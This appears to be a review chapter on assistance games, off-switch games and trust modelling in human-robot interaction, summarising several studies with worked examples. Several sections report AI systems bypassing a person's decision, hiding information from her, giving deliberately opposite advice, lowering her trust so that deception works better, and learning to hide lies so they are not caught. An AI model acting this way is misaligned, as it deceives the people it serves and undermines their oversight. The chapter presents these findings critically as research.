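*Human Control* (2023) proves that a machine in an assistance game will shut down when it should if four conditions hold. One is that the person never asks for shutdown when it isn't needed. Another is that the machine knows what the person has observed, which is often unrealistic.

Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, show that hidden information can give even a well-designed assistant a reason to bypass a perfectly rational person. In their example, an assistant has some code for deleting files on a woman's computer. She knows whether her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and the assistant knows whether the code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0. Running it is worth:

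| Her system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks permission, she learns nothing about the code from being asked. On version 1.0, running the code would be worth −1 on average, so she refuses, and on version 2.0 she agrees. The average result is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.

They do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. She then knows from being asked that the code is modern, so she can refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0. The average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75.

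If the assistant could tell her which code it had, she could make every decision herself and they would average 2. Garber and colleagues prove that always deferring is optimal when the assistant can communicate everything it has observed. But in some games, giving the person more information, or letting the assistant send a few more kinds of message, makes the best assistant defer less often. The person still benefits on average, but if she sees the assistant bypass her, she can't easily tell whether it is helping or has a fault like the one Carey describes.

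An assistant may also have reasons to limit what the person sees. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024), in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, identify three, all of which apply even when it wants exactly what she wants:

- **To send a message.** If it has no better way to communicate, what it hides can tell her something more important than what she loses.
- **To learn her preferences.** A navigation app could hide which route is faster to find out which one she prefers for other reasons. This incentive disappears if she can tell the app what she wants.
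- **To prevent mistakes.** If she chooses noisily and extra information would make her err more, the assistant may do better by leaving it out.

A person who knows the assistant's policy can still form accurate probabilities about the world, although she will be less certain, but someone who takes what she sees at face value could be misled.

### AssistanceZero

Until recently, researchers had solved assistance games only in toy settings with fewer than 20 possible goals. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, trained an assistant to help people build houses in the video game Minecraft. Only the person sees the blueprint. With ten types of block and 1,100 positions, there are over 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. Both players gain 1 point for each correct change and lose 1 for each incorrect one.

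The researchers first tried PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm that learns from rewards without planning ahead. Early in training, most blocks the assistant placed were wrong, so it learned to do almost nothing. Rewarding it only for its own actions helped slightly, but the researchers warn that this could teach an assistant to stop the person from acting so that it can earn the rewards itself.

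AssistanceZero separates predicting the goal from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and Go by simulating possible continuations and exploring the promising ones further. AlphaZero knows the rules and can see who is winning, but the assistant knows neither what the person will do next nor which blocks are correct. Training therefore repeats three steps:

1. A neural network reads everything that has happened so far. It predicts which block belongs in each position and what the person will do next.
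2. A search simulates possible actions, using these predictions to estimate the person's responses and the average reward.
3. The network learns from the person's real actions, the real blueprint and the actions the search preferred.

These are the results with a simulated person and unfamiliar houses:

| Assistant | House completed | Person's building actions | Share built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
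| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| Best version of PPO | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

The assistant also needs to train with a realistic model of a person. Simulated people who planned nearly optimally finished about 80 per cent of a house in three minutes, compared with 25 per cent for real people, and assistants trained with these simulated people did worst. Models that copied recorded human actions predicted people well but built too slowly. The best assistants trained with a model that combined the two approaches, using a policy copied from human actions to guide a planner.

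Laidlaw and colleagues then asked 16 people to build a house alone and with each of three helpers. On a five-point scale of helpfulness, the participants rated AssistanceZero 3.1, an expert human 4.0 and an assistant trained by imitation 1.7. They needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than when they worked alone. They were also impressed by how it learned from corrections. After someone broke one or two misplaced blocks, it would remove others like them.

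The comparison with imitation is somewhat unfair, since the imitation-trained assistant had only nine recorded sessions of expert help to learn from. The study provides stronger evidence that assistance games can work with an enormous number of goals. But the assistance-game assistant was given the exact form of the reward, and the goals resembled houses it had trained on. Neither would be true of a person's wishes in general, so the study doesn't address the kind of error Carey describes.

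The researchers also sketch how to train a chatbot this way, though they have not tested the idea. One language model would play a user with a hidden task, and another would judge whether the chatbot had completed it. The chatbot would then have a reason to ask clarifying questions and little to gain from merely appearing successful.

### How much inference helps

It can matter more that a machine plans for its uncertainty than that it reduces it. Lin, Ghoreishi and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Human-AI Collaboration via Probabilistic Intent Inference*, simulated a person and an AI agent who share nine tasks in a small maze. The agent estimates which task the person is heading for, so that it can do a different one. Its policy takes into account both players' positions, the tasks already done and the probability of each intention. The researchers compared it with simpler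 methods, such as acting as if the most likely intention were certain:

| Method | True intention known | Intention inferred | No information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans with all the probabilities | 776.07 | 775.21 | 773.42 |
| Assumes the most likely intention | 768.74 | 763.13 | 754.47 |

Inferring the person's intention raised the full method's score by only 1.8 points, less than the 2-point penalty for a single step. Even without any information, the full method beat the simpler method with perfect information. This is probably because the agent already knew everything that had to be done, so it could make progress whatever the person did next. In the house-building game, by contrast, an assistant that knew nothing about the blueprint could do little beyond digging foundations.

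### Helping without inferring a reward

A machine could avoid estimating rewards by helping people achieve whatever they want. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) describes training an assistant to increase a person's empowerment, which is how much their actions influence what happens later. For example, if a robot can't predict whether a woman is going to the station or the pharmacy, it can clear both paths.

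The algorithm learns numerical representations that indicate how likely each future state, g, is after a given pair of actions. It then rewards the assistant with

r = (φ(s, a_R, a_H) − φ′(s, a_R)) · ψ(g),

where φ represents the present situation with her action included, φ′ represents it without her action, and ψ represents the future state. The reward is high when her action makes g much more likely than the assistant's action alone would suggest. The assistant needs no list of goals and no assumption about how well she pursues them.

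This avoids the errors that come from a wrong reward function, but people do not always want influence. Once the woman has decided to go to the station, she may prefer a lift there to a choice of clear paths. The method also cannot identify which options would be bad for the person, so it would rate the toddler in the self-driving car as better off with the off switch.

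## Estimating how much a person trusts the machine

A navigation app may correctly infer that a woman is hurrying to the pharmacy and suggest the fastest street, but she may ignore the suggestion because the app led her to a locked gate last week. In the off-switch game, the person knew what the robot's proposal was worth to her. But people often can't judge a machine's advice themselves, so their response also depends on how much they trust the machine.

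Researchers usually treat trust as a hidden state linked to the machine's performance and the person's behaviour, both of which the machine can observe. A trust dynamics model describes how the machine's successes and failures change a person's trust. A trust-behaviour model describes how trust affects what the person does, especially whether she relies on the machine. The machine can therefore estimate trust from its own record, from her reliance or from both.

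### Successes and failures

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, estimate trust from the machine's record. They represent it with a Beta distribution, which spreads probability over the numbers from 0 to 1. Its two parameters, a and b, act as running counts of good and bad experiences, and the estimate of trust is the mean:

trust = a / (a + b)

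Suppose the woman starts with a = 6 and b = 4, so her trust in the app is 0.60. The app's next suggestion works out and adds 2 to a, which raises her trust to 8/12, or 0.67. The one after that fails and adds 4 to b, which lowers it to 8/16, or 0.50.

People differ in how strongly they react, so the model fits four numbers to each person: the starting values of a and b, the amount a success adds to a, and the amount a failure adds to b. For most people, a failure adds more to b than a success adds to a.

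As the counts grow, each new experience changes trust less, so trust settles down. If the app is right a fraction r of the time, this woman's trust approaches

2r / (2r + 4(1 − r)).

For an app that is right 80 per cent of the time, this is 0.67. But failures don't always have the larger effect. If she starts with a = 1 and b = 9, her trust is 0.10. A success raises it to 0.25, while a failure lowers it only to 0.07, because she already expected the app to fail.

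Guo and Yang tested the model on 39 people who supervised four simulated drones searching for threats and rated their trust after each of 100 trials. For each person, the model learned what was typical from the other 38, then adjusted its estimates using some of that person's own ratings. Its typical error was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, significantly smaller than that of earlier models.

The program didn't use data on whether people relied on the drones. This is convenient when the machine can't observe reliance, but the model misses any change in trust that the machine's record doesn't explain. If a friend told the woman that the app had sent him to a locked gate, the app would still estimate her trust from its successes with her.

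### What reliance reveals

Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava (2024) inferred trust from behaviour in *Trust-Aware Assistance Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy*. They asked people to supervise a simulated robot that collected objects from shelves, and each person could take over or let the robot continue. They assumed that trust was either high or low at any moment, and fitted a model to the behaviour of 33 people without using their survey answers.

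When nothing stood between the robot and the object, people let it continue 100 per cent of the time if their trust was high and 97 per cent if it was low. When obstacles were in the way, the figures were 94 and 43 per cent.

Suppose the robot initially estimates a 50 per cent chance that its supervisor's trust is high. If she lets it collect an easy object, Bayes' rule raises the probability only to 51 per cent. If she lets it collect a difficult one, the probability rises to 69 per cent, and if she takes over from the robot, the probability falls to 10 per cent. A company would therefore learn almost nothing about people's trust by counting how often they used its robot for easy jobs.

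The researchers then compared the model's estimates with survey answers. The estimated probability of high trust rose with people's ratings, which supports calling the hidden state trust. But nobody chose any of the lowest three points on the 11-point scale, and the estimates for low trust are imprecise. The 43 per cent figure, for example, has a standard error of 15 percentage points.

Under the model, lost trust also seems to return often after the robot succeeds with a difficult object, but not after it succeeds with an easy one. Asking for help with a difficult object restored trust an estimated 13 per cent of the time. Mangalindan and colleagues suggest that people may see a robot that asks for help as cautious, but the estimate has a standard error of 17 percentage points, so asking may have no effect.

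They used the model to design a robot that asks for help with difficult objects unless it is at least 73 per cent sure that the supervisor's trust is high. With 18 new people, the robot's median score was 84, compared with 69 for a robot that ignored trust and never asked for help. This is good evidence that the model is useful for people outside the original group. But the researchers had estimated that trying a difficult object was worth only 1.02 points to a robot that ignores trust, compared with 1 point for asking for help. Testing a third robot that always asked for help with difficult objects would have shown how much of the gain came from estimating trust.

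### Clearing a table

A robot can also choose its actions for their effect on trust. Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018), in *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, built a trust-POMDP, a POMDP in which the hidden part of the state is the person's trust, on a scale from 1 to 7. Their robot clears three plastic bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass from a table. Each time it reaches for an object, the person can let it continue or pick up the object herself. The team's reward depends on the result:

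| Object | Robot succeeds | Robot fails | Person takes over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Can of fish | 2 | −4 | 0 |
| Wine glass | 3 | −9 | 0 |

Suppose the person thinks the robot will succeed with probability p, which rises with her trust. Letting it take the glass is then worth 3p − 9(1 − p) = 12p − 9 to her on average. The model uses the softmax rule, so

P(she lets it take the glass) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(12p − 9))).

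Raising p from 0.6 to 0.9 increases the probability that she lets the robot take the glass from 14 to 86 per cent, but for a bottle the increase is only from 65 to 71 per cent. The robot can therefore start with bottles even if her trust is low, and each success makes her more likely to let it take the glass later.

At each step, the robot estimates the probability of each trust level and predicts how the person would respond to each possible action. It chooses the action that leads to the highest long-term reward, accounting for how success, failure or an intervention would change the person's trust. Then it updates its estimate.

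The researchers fitted the model to data from 222 people who watched videos of the robot online, decided whether to intervene and rated their trust after each object. Including trust improved the model's predictions of people's choices only slightly, even though it added several parameters. People also varied widely.

In the main experiments, the robot always succeeded. The trust-POMDP robot moved the bottles first and the glass last, while a comparison robot that ignored trust started with the glass. In an online experiment with 201 people, people intervened 31 per cent less for the glass and 54 per cent less for the can with the trust-POMDP robot than with the comparison robot. In an experiment with 20 people and a real robot, the reductions were 71 per cent for the glass and 100 per cent for the can. Teams with the trust-POMDP robot earned significantly higher rewards in both experiments.

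Average trust did not differ significantly between the two robots. The trust-POMDP robot did better because people's trust had already risen by the time it reached for the risky objects. Any robot that always started with the bottles might have had the same advantage, so the experiments are good evidence for taking trust into account when planning, but weaker evidence about how accurately the robot estimated it.

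### Inferring values and trust together

So far, the person's goals have been known to the machine. If they aren't, then when she follows the machine's advice, she may trust it, or the advice may have matched what she would have done anyway.

In *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023), Bhat, Shi and their colleagues designed a robot that infers a person's values and trust together. In their simulated mission, a soldier and a drone search a town for gunmen. At each site, a program recommends whether to send in an armoured robot first, and the participant decides. Waiting for the armoured robot takes about 15 seconds, but a soldier who goes in without it loses 5 points of health if a gunman is inside.

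The model gives each participant a weight w between 0 and 1 for health, and the remaining weight, 1 − w, for time:

reward = −w × health lost − (1 − w) × time lost

Let t be her trust and q the probability that she would choose the recommended action without advice. The model assumes that she accepts the advice outright with probability t and otherwise decides for herself using the softmax rule. The total probability that she complies is therefore

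t + (1 − t)q.

Suppose the program recommends the armoured robot. She might be a cautious person who would have chosen it anyway (q = 0.9) or a hurried one who probably wouldn't have (q = 0.1):

| Her trust | Cautious person complies | Hurried person complies |
|---|---|---|
| t = 0.9 | 99% | 91% |
| t = 0.2 | 92% | 28% |

The program can learn almost nothing about a person's values from her compliance if she trusts it a lot, but it can learn much more from someone who trusts it little.

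Assuming the wrong level of trust can seriously distort the program's estimate of what she is like. Suppose the program initially assigns equal probabilities to her being cautious or hurried, and she follows its advice at three similar sites. If her trust is 0.9, the probability that she is cautious should rise only to 56 per cent, but if the program wrongly assumes that her trust is 0.2, it will put that probability at 97 per cent.

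Refusals are more informative. She refuses with probability (1 − t)(1 − q), so a hurried person is nine times as likely to refuse as a cautious one, whatever her level of trust. But at t = 0.9 even the hurried person refuses only 9 per cent of the time, so the program may have to wait a long time to see a refusal.

The table also shows how a person's values affect what the program can learn about her trust. A cautious person complies nearly as often when her trust is low as when it is high. Advice that differs from what she would have chosen on her own is a much better test of her trust in the program.

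The program uses Bayesian IRL to update its probabilities for w after each choice, and the Beta model to update its estimate of her trust. A recommendation counts as a success if, by her own values, it turned out at least as well as the alternative. Advising against armour when a gunman is inside is a failure for someone who cares about health, but could be a success for someone who cares only about speed. If the program misjudges her values, it can therefore misjudge her trust, and that error then affects how it interprets her next choice.

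### Two experiments

Bhat and Shi's team compared three versions of the program. The first assumed the participant's values matched its own without learning anything about them. The second inferred her values and used them to predict her trust and behaviour, but still based its advice on its own values. The third inferred her values and adopted them.

Each participant completed a mission of 40 sites with each version and rated their trust on a slider after every site. In the first experiment, with 30 people, the learning versions started with a good prior based on earlier participants' preferences. In the second, with 24 people, those versions started with all values of w equally likely.

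| | No learning | Infers her values but keeps its own | Adopts her values |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Good prior** | | | |
| Average trust (0–1) | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Recommendations followed, out of 40 | 36.0 | 35.3 | 36.0 |
| Intention to rely on it (1–7) | 4.34 | 4.10 | 3.70 |
| Team performance | 61.5 | 60.3 | 55.8 |
| **No informative prior** | | | |
| Average trust (0–1) | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
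| Recommendations followed, out of 40 | 28.2 | 28.7 | 35.6 |
| Intention to rely on it (1–7) | 2.16 | 2.38 | 3.58 |
| Team performance | 45.9 | 49.1 | 51.6 |

When the machine lacked a good prior, people trusted it much more if it adopted their values. Inferring their values without acting on them made little difference. People also reported less frustration and thought they had done better with the version that adopted their values. But the researchers found no statistically significant differences in actual performance, measured by the health and time remaining, weighted by each person's stated preferences. With only 24 people, the study could have missed a moderate improvement.

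When the machine started with a good prior, adapting to each person brought no benefit. People even said they were less willing to rely on the version that adopted their values than on the version that did not learn. Bhat and Shi suggest that small changes in the adaptive version's advice may have made it seem unpredictable.

Average trust in the program that learns nothing was 0.73 in the first experiment and 0.42 in the second, even though the prior should not affect such a program. Its fixed values may have been closer to the participants' in the first experiment. The paper doesn't state those values, so we can't attribute the difference between the two experiments to the prior alone.

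The increase in compliance from about 28 to 36 recommendations is also ambiguous, because a program that adopts a person's values will more often recommend what she would have done anyway. The compliance formula implies that she would then follow more of its advice even if her trust stayed the same.

Shared values don't guarantee trust either. *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2024) reports simulations in which conflicting values reduced trust mainly when threats were common. But when threats were rare, a very cautious simulated person could lose trust in an equally cautious robot. If only 30 per cent of sites contain a threat, the robot's advice to use armour will look like a waste of time at the other 70 per cent. The simulated person judged the advice by what happened, even though the robot had chosen what was best on average. The researchers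 built this way of judging into the simulation, so the result shows that the problem is possible but doesn't show how common it is.

### Gaze and physiological signals

A person's reliance on a machine gives evidence of trust only when the person has a decision to make, but sensors can take readings continuously. In *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming*, Webb and Hunt (2026) list several features of gaze that researchers have linked to trust, including how long people look at something and how wide their pupils are. A supervisor who keeps checking the robot's gripper may be worried that it will drop something, or she may find the gripper interesting.

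*What Can Robots Teach Us About Trust and Reliance?* (Wacquez, Zibetti and colleagues, 2025) cites studies that detected trust with 68 per cent accuracy from heart rate, 69 per cent from the skin's electrical activity and 84 per cent from facial features. People can hide distrust behind a smile, while heart rate and skin activity are harder to control. But both also respond to stress and excitement, so a change in either may have nothing to do with trust.

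*PPTP* (Guo, Fan and colleagues, 2025) combined several signals. Thirty people took turns with a robot arm to stack ten blocks, while sensors recorded their heart, skin and muscle activity. People could see the blocks directly in the easy task, relied on camera images in the medium task, and saw those images upside down in the hard task. After each block, they filled in a questionnaire about their trust. A camera system also measured how far each block was off-centre and estimated the risk that the structure would collapse.

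The program classified trust as low, medium or high:

| Information used | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Muscle activity | 70.4% |
| State of the structure | 73.1% |
| Heart activity | 77.1% |
| Skin activity | 77.3% |
| All three physiological signals | 78.5% |
| Physiological signals and state of the structure | 81.1% |

With seven levels of trust, the full system was 74.3 per cent accurate. With three levels, the state of the blocks alone gave 73.1 per cent accuracy, and adding sensors to people's bodies improved this by only 8 percentage points.

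### What the labels measured

The 81 per cent figure measures agreement with the questionnaires. The researchers applied each questionnaire score to all the sensor readings between one block and the next, as if trust stayed constant during that time. The system therefore had no labels for the moment-by-moment changes that continuous sensors might reveal.

The program may also have detected something other than trust. People reported the least trust in the easy task and the most in the hard one, and their mental workload followed the same pattern, so a program could do well by detecting effort. The state of the blocks could also have helped it identify the task, since each task had a different target structure. To separate trust from effort, researchers would need to compare people who trusted the robot to different degrees while doing equally demanding work.

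It is unclear whether the system would work for new people. Guo and colleagues note that physiological responses vary greatly between individuals, but they don't describe testing the system on people it wasn't trained on. If readings from the same person appeared in both the training and test data, the system could have learned that person's usual responses instead of general signs of trust.

Sun, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information*, recorded the gaze, heart activity, skin activity and skin temperature of 40 people as they read health information. Their program used these signals to distinguish high from low trust with 73 per cent accuracy, which was lower than the block-stacking system's even though the program had only two levels to distinguish. The program also explained about a third of the variation in the detailed ratings.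 The study concerned trust in written information, so it doesn't show how well a similar program would work with robots.

Sun and colleagues point out that people may answer questionnaires the way they think others want them to. Webb and Hunt cite Chita-Tegmark and colleagues (2021), who found that people interpret the same words differently and have different ideas of what a robot is. A program trained to predict questionnaire answers will learn these biases.

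Different measures of trust can also give different results, so a study's conclusion may depend on which one it uses. In the first experiment by Bhat and Shi's team, people gave almost the same trust ratings to the program that learned nothing and the one that adopted their values, and they followed both programs' advice equally often. But they said they were less willing to rely on the one that adopted their values.

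Wacquez and colleagues raise the more basic objection that a robot can disappoint someone but can't betray them. In sociology, trust between people involves mutual obligations and the possibility of betrayal, so a sociologist might conclude that robotics researchers are studying reliance and calling it trust. Wacquez and colleagues propose a broader definition that would include how people engage with machines in practice. A navigation app doesn't need an agreed definition of trust if it only has to predict whether the woman will follow its next suggestion. The definition matters more if the company wants to claim that people trust the app.

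### Learning to manipulate trust

A machine that can predict how its actions affect trust can also learn to change trust for its own purposes. *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction* (Guo, Shi and Yang, 2021) shows how this can happen even when the robot's only goal is to help the team.

In a simulated mission, a robot advises a person whether to wear protective gear at each of 15 sites. In the "disuse" model, a person who doesn't accept the advice uses her own judgement. In the "reverse psychology" model, she does the opposite of what the robot recommends, as psychologists have reported people doing with each other.

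Suppose the woman's trust in her navigation app is 0.2 and the app calculates that the main road is best for her. Under the reverse psychology model, she will take the main road 20 per cent of the time if the app recommends it and 80 per cent of the time if it recommends the park, so the app can get a better result by giving bad advice. If her trust were 0.8, she would take the main road 80 per cent of the time on honest advice. Very low trust is therefore as useful to the app as very high trust.

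Under the disuse model, q is now the probability that she would choose the main road on her own. She takes the main road with probability t + (1 − t)q if the app recommends it and (1 − t)q if the app recommends the park. Honestly recommending the main road instead of the park raises this probability by t, so lying never helps on a single trip.

In the simulations, one robot assumed reverse psychology, meaning that a person who distrusted it would do the opposite of what it advised. When trust was low, it therefore recommended the opposite of what it wanted the person to do. When trust was close to 0.5, the robot tended to lower it, because failures changed trust faster than successes and lower trust made the deception more effective at later sites.

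The researchers' remedy was to give the robot a bonus for actions that increased trust. The bonus was largest at the beginning of the mission and shrank over time. The table shows the average results for an accurate robot when trust started at 0.33. Scores are negative because they count injuries and lost time, so a score closer to zero is better:

| What the robot assumes | Score if people do the opposite | Score if people use their own judgement | Final trust |
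|---|---|---|---|
| People do the opposite | −768 | −809 | 0.22 |
| The same, with a bonus for gaining trust | −833 | −763 | 0.35 |
| People use their own judgement | −878 | −711 | 0.48 |

Deception produced the best score when people did the opposite of what the robot advised. But if they used their own judgement, the deceptive robot did much worse than the one with the correct model, and still reduced their trust. The bonus discouraged deception in most situations, but at the last site, where little of it remained, a robot that people distrusted still gave the opposite advice.

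### Rewarding trust

A machine rewarded for being trusted can also learn to hide its deception. In *ToP-ToM*, Yu, Serhan and Cangelosi (2023) simulated the card game Cheat, in which an opponent places cards face down and says what they are. A simulated player must decide whether to accuse the opponent of cheating, with advice from a robot teammate that knows the answer.

Suppose the player distrusts the robot and does the opposite of what it advises. If the opponent is honest, the robot can advise an accusation. The player stays silent, so the cards remain face down and nobody discovers the robot's lie. If the opponent is cheating, the robot can advise silence. The player then makes an accusation, the cards are turned over, and everyone sees that the robot's advice was wrong.

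The researchers compared a robot rewarded only for the team's performance with two that also received a reward for trust. One received it all the time, and the other, called ToP-ToM, received it only when trust was below 0.5. They counted how often each robot successfully used reverse psychology, and how often the player made the right decision when trust was low:

| What the robot is rewarded for | Deceptions the player could discover | Deceptions that stayed hidden | Right decisions when trust was low |
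|---|---|---|---|
| Team performance | 3,484 | 454 | 73% |
| Performance and trust | 1,338 | 1,547 | 54% |
| Performance, and trust when it is low (ToP-ToM) | 192 | 1,468 | 42% |

ToP-ToM used much less reverse psychology overall than the robot rewarded only for performance, but had more than three times as many hidden deceptions. In the simulation, the player's trust changes only when the cards are turned over, so the robot loses no trust reward for a lie that nobody discovers. Yu and colleagues describe the result as a good balance between trust and performance, but it could also be described as teaching the robot to avoid getting caught. When trust was low, ToP-ToM's advice also led to fewer right decisions than random advice, which led to the right decision 53 per cent of the time.

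A real machine might have other ways to protect its reputation. *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (Mangalindan, Kandikonda and colleagues, 2025) compared what a delivery robot could say after a failure. Long explanations were best at restoring lost trust, but denial was best at preventing its loss. The robot in the study didn't choose these responses to maximise trust, but one that did could learn to deny its mistakes.

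### Matching trust to ability

Chen and colleagues propose matching a person's trust to what the robot can do, because too much trust can be as harmful as too little. In a simulation, their table-clearing robot had a 90 per cent chance of dropping the wine glass. The robot first reached for the can to see whether the person would intervene. If she didn't, it inferred that she trusted it too much and deliberately failed to pick up the bottles, so that she would take over when it reached for the glass.

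This robot's average reward was −1.36, compared with −1.65 for a robot that maximised trust, but it corrected the person's excessive trust by misleading her about its ability to handle bottles. Chen and colleagues explain that their robot arm couldn't speak. A robot that could speak might instead warn her that it was likely to drop the glass.

Webb and Hunt suggest aiming for trust that is good enough for the task. If a person's trust is too low for a robot to act alone, the team can raise her trust or give her more control, so that the task requires less trust. They want the robot to refer ethically difficult decisions to a person, such as whether to continue a search or help a civilian leave the area. A navigation app could similarly show the woman both routes, with their times and any reports of locked gates, and let her choose.

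## Estimating a person's competence, willingness and goodwill

Before the navigation app acts on the woman's report of a locked gate, it must estimate whether she can do the task and whether she will. This estimate is called artificial trust.

Distinguishing inability from unwillingness helps the machine respond sensibly. If the woman never reports a locked gate because she can't find the button, the app could show her where it is. If she can't be bothered, the app would do better to ask someone else.

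### Traits and cues

Centeio Jorge and colleagues call the inner traits that make someone trustworthy "krypta" and the visible behaviour that gives evidence of them "manifesta". Their krypta are ability, benevolence and integrity, which come from a 1995 model of trust in organisations by Mayer, Davis and Schoorman. To study possible manifesta, they designed a game in which people fetch supermarket products for two software agents, X and Z:

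| Trait | Meaning | Cue in the game |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | Having the skills for the task | Little time and few moves per product |
| Benevolence | Wishing the partner well, apart from any gain to oneself | Share of successful deliveries that go to X |
| Integrity | Keeping to principles the partner would accept | Few lies, few abandoned tasks, and no difference between X and Z in either |

Ability affects whether a person can do a task, while all three traits affect whether they will.

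Choosing the cues took some judgement. The researchers counted giving up on a product against integrity, although it might show a lack of ability, because the tasks were easy and everyone had practised. They also counted lying to Z but never to X against integrity, although it might show loyalty to X.

### Learning what a person can do

Azevedo-Sa, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Bi-directional Model for Natural and Artificial Trust in Human–Robot Collaboration*, estimate ability from a record of successes and failures. They rate each ability from 0 to 1 and give each task a requirement, d, on the same scale. The machine assumes that the person's ability lies between a lower limit, ℓ, and an upper limit, u, with every value in between equally likely. Its trust is the probability that their ability meets the requirement:

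trust = (u − d) / (u − ℓ), for d between ℓ and u.

Trust is 1 for tasks that require less than ℓ and 0 for tasks that require more than u.

At first ℓ is 0 and u is 1. If the person succeeds at a task whose requirement lies between ℓ and u, ℓ rises to that requirement, and if they fail, u falls to it. Surprising results widen the range. If the person fails at a task easier than ℓ, ℓ falls to that task's requirement, and if they succeed at one harder than u, u rises to that task's requirement.

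Suppose the app is considering asking the woman whether a flooded path is passable, which requires an ability of 0.6:

| Latest result | Range for her ability | Trust for the flooded path |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0 to 1 | 0.40 |
| Succeeds at a task of 0.4 | 0.4 to 1 | 0.67 |
| Fails at a task of 0.8 | 0.4 to 0.8 | 0.50 |
| Fails at a task of 0.2 | 0.2 to 0.8 | 0.33 |

Oddly, this rule can produce less trust after a success at a harder task. If she now succeeded at a task of difficulty 0.7, ℓ would rise to 0.7 and the app would trust her completely with the flooded path. If she succeeded at a task of difficulty 0.9 instead, only u would rise, and trust would be just 0.43. The rule also doesn't account for luck, since one success within the range is enough for full trust in every easier task.

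When a task needs several abilities, the machine multiplies its trust in each. But a failure doesn't show which ability was lacking, so the machine can lower the limits for all of them. If a new volunteer fails a task that requires 0.3 for eyesight and 0.8 for map reading, the upper limit for their eyesight falls to 0.3, even if they only misread the map. The machine then stops trusting them with any task that requires better eyesight than that.

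Azevedo-Sa and colleagues also describe a slower method, which keeps the whole record and chooses the limits that best match the person's success rate at each level of difficulty, so single results matter less. They tested it on a simulated agent with two fixed abilities, and the estimates became more accurate as the agent attempted more tasks. Their experiment with 284 people instead studied people's trust in a self-driving car.

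Azevedo-Sa and colleagues say the same scale could represent honesty or benevolence. Someone would then have to decide how much honesty each task requires. The researchers acknowledge that rating tasks is subjective even for ordinary skills.

### Dividing the work

A machine can use these estimates to decide who does what. In *Heterogeneous human–robot task allocation based on artificial trust*, Ali, Azevedo-Sa and colleagues (2022) assign each task to the human or robot with the highest expected reward, given the trust in that agent, the value of the task and the cost of using the agent.

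For example, suppose a correct report on the flooded path earns a reward of 10. Asking the woman subtracts 1 and sending a drone subtracts 6, but the drone succeeds 90 per cent of the time. At a trust of 0.5, the expected reward from asking her is 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4, compared with 0.9 × 10 − 6 = 3 for the drone, so the app asks her. If trust falls to 0.33, the expected reward from asking her falls to 2.3 and the app sends the drone instead. The app then gets no new evidence about her, so an estimate that is too low may stay too low.

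A robot that estimates its trust in a person separately for each task can also divide work better than one that uses a single score. In *Computational models of artificial and natural trust in robotics*, Vinanzi, Romeo and colleagues (2026) give the example of a robot that helps someone set a table. If the person often drops dishes, the robot can offer to carry them and suggest that the person fetch the cutlery.

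A review of 101 papers from 2013 to 2023 that tested a mathematical model of a person's trust in a machine or a machine's trust in a person found that most of the experiments took place in simulation. None of the papers that used self-driving cars had the car assess a person's trustworthiness, although a car that hands control back to its driver depends on the driver being ready. The review calls for more experiments in person.

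### Reliable informants

When we ask someone for information, their honesty matters as well as their skill. Vinanzi, Patacchiola and colleagues (2019), in *Would a robot trust you?*, designed a control system that lets a robot estimate how far it can trust the people it deals with and use the estimate in its decisions. The system draws on memories of how reliable each person has been and on theory of mind.

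The design follows how children develop. *Shall I Trust You?*, a paper on trust between children and robots, cites a study in which four-year-olds preferred to trust someone who had been accurate before, while three-year-olds did not. Researchers have linked this change to children's growing understanding of other minds.

Theory of mind helps because a false report may be a lie or an honest mistake, depending on what the person knew. Suppose the app thinks that 10 per cent of reporters are pranksters, who give false reports 80 per cent of the time. Honest people are wrong 2 per cent of the time when standing at the gate and 30 per cent of the time when reporting from memory. If a report made at the gate turns out to be false, the probability that it came from a prankster is

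(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.02) = 0.82.

If the reporter was relying on memory, the probability is only 0.23. An app that just counted wrong reports would treat the two people alike.

### Fifty-four people in a supermarket

Centeio Jorge and colleagues tested their cues with 54 people, most of them aged 25 to 34. Each participant had ten minutes to collect as many products as possible in a two-dimensional on-screen supermarket. Agents X and Z each asked for a product, and the participant chose which agent to help. The agent they turned down then asked for something else.

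People could give up on a product, or lie by pressing "Collected" without bringing the right one. A successful delivery earned the person and the team 10 points each. If the person lied, they still earned 10 points, but the team lost 5. If they gave up, they and the team each lost 5.

The researchers divided people into four groups to make their behaviour vary more. The first group played the basic game. The second could see every product from a distance, which made the task easier. The third imagined that X was a friend, and the fourth imagined they were working in a temporary job that paid according to their personal score.

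Afterwards, everyone rated their own ability, benevolence towards X and integrity. The researchers compared these answers with the game's records:

| Self-rating | Behaviour in the game | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Overall trustworthiness | Share of X's requests completed | 0.5 |
| Overall trustworthiness | Number of X's requests completed | 0.3 |
| Ability | Time per product | −0.2 |
| Benevolence towards X | Share of deliveries that went to X | 0.3 |
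| Integrity | Honesty | 0.1 |
| Integrity | Not giving up | 0.0 |

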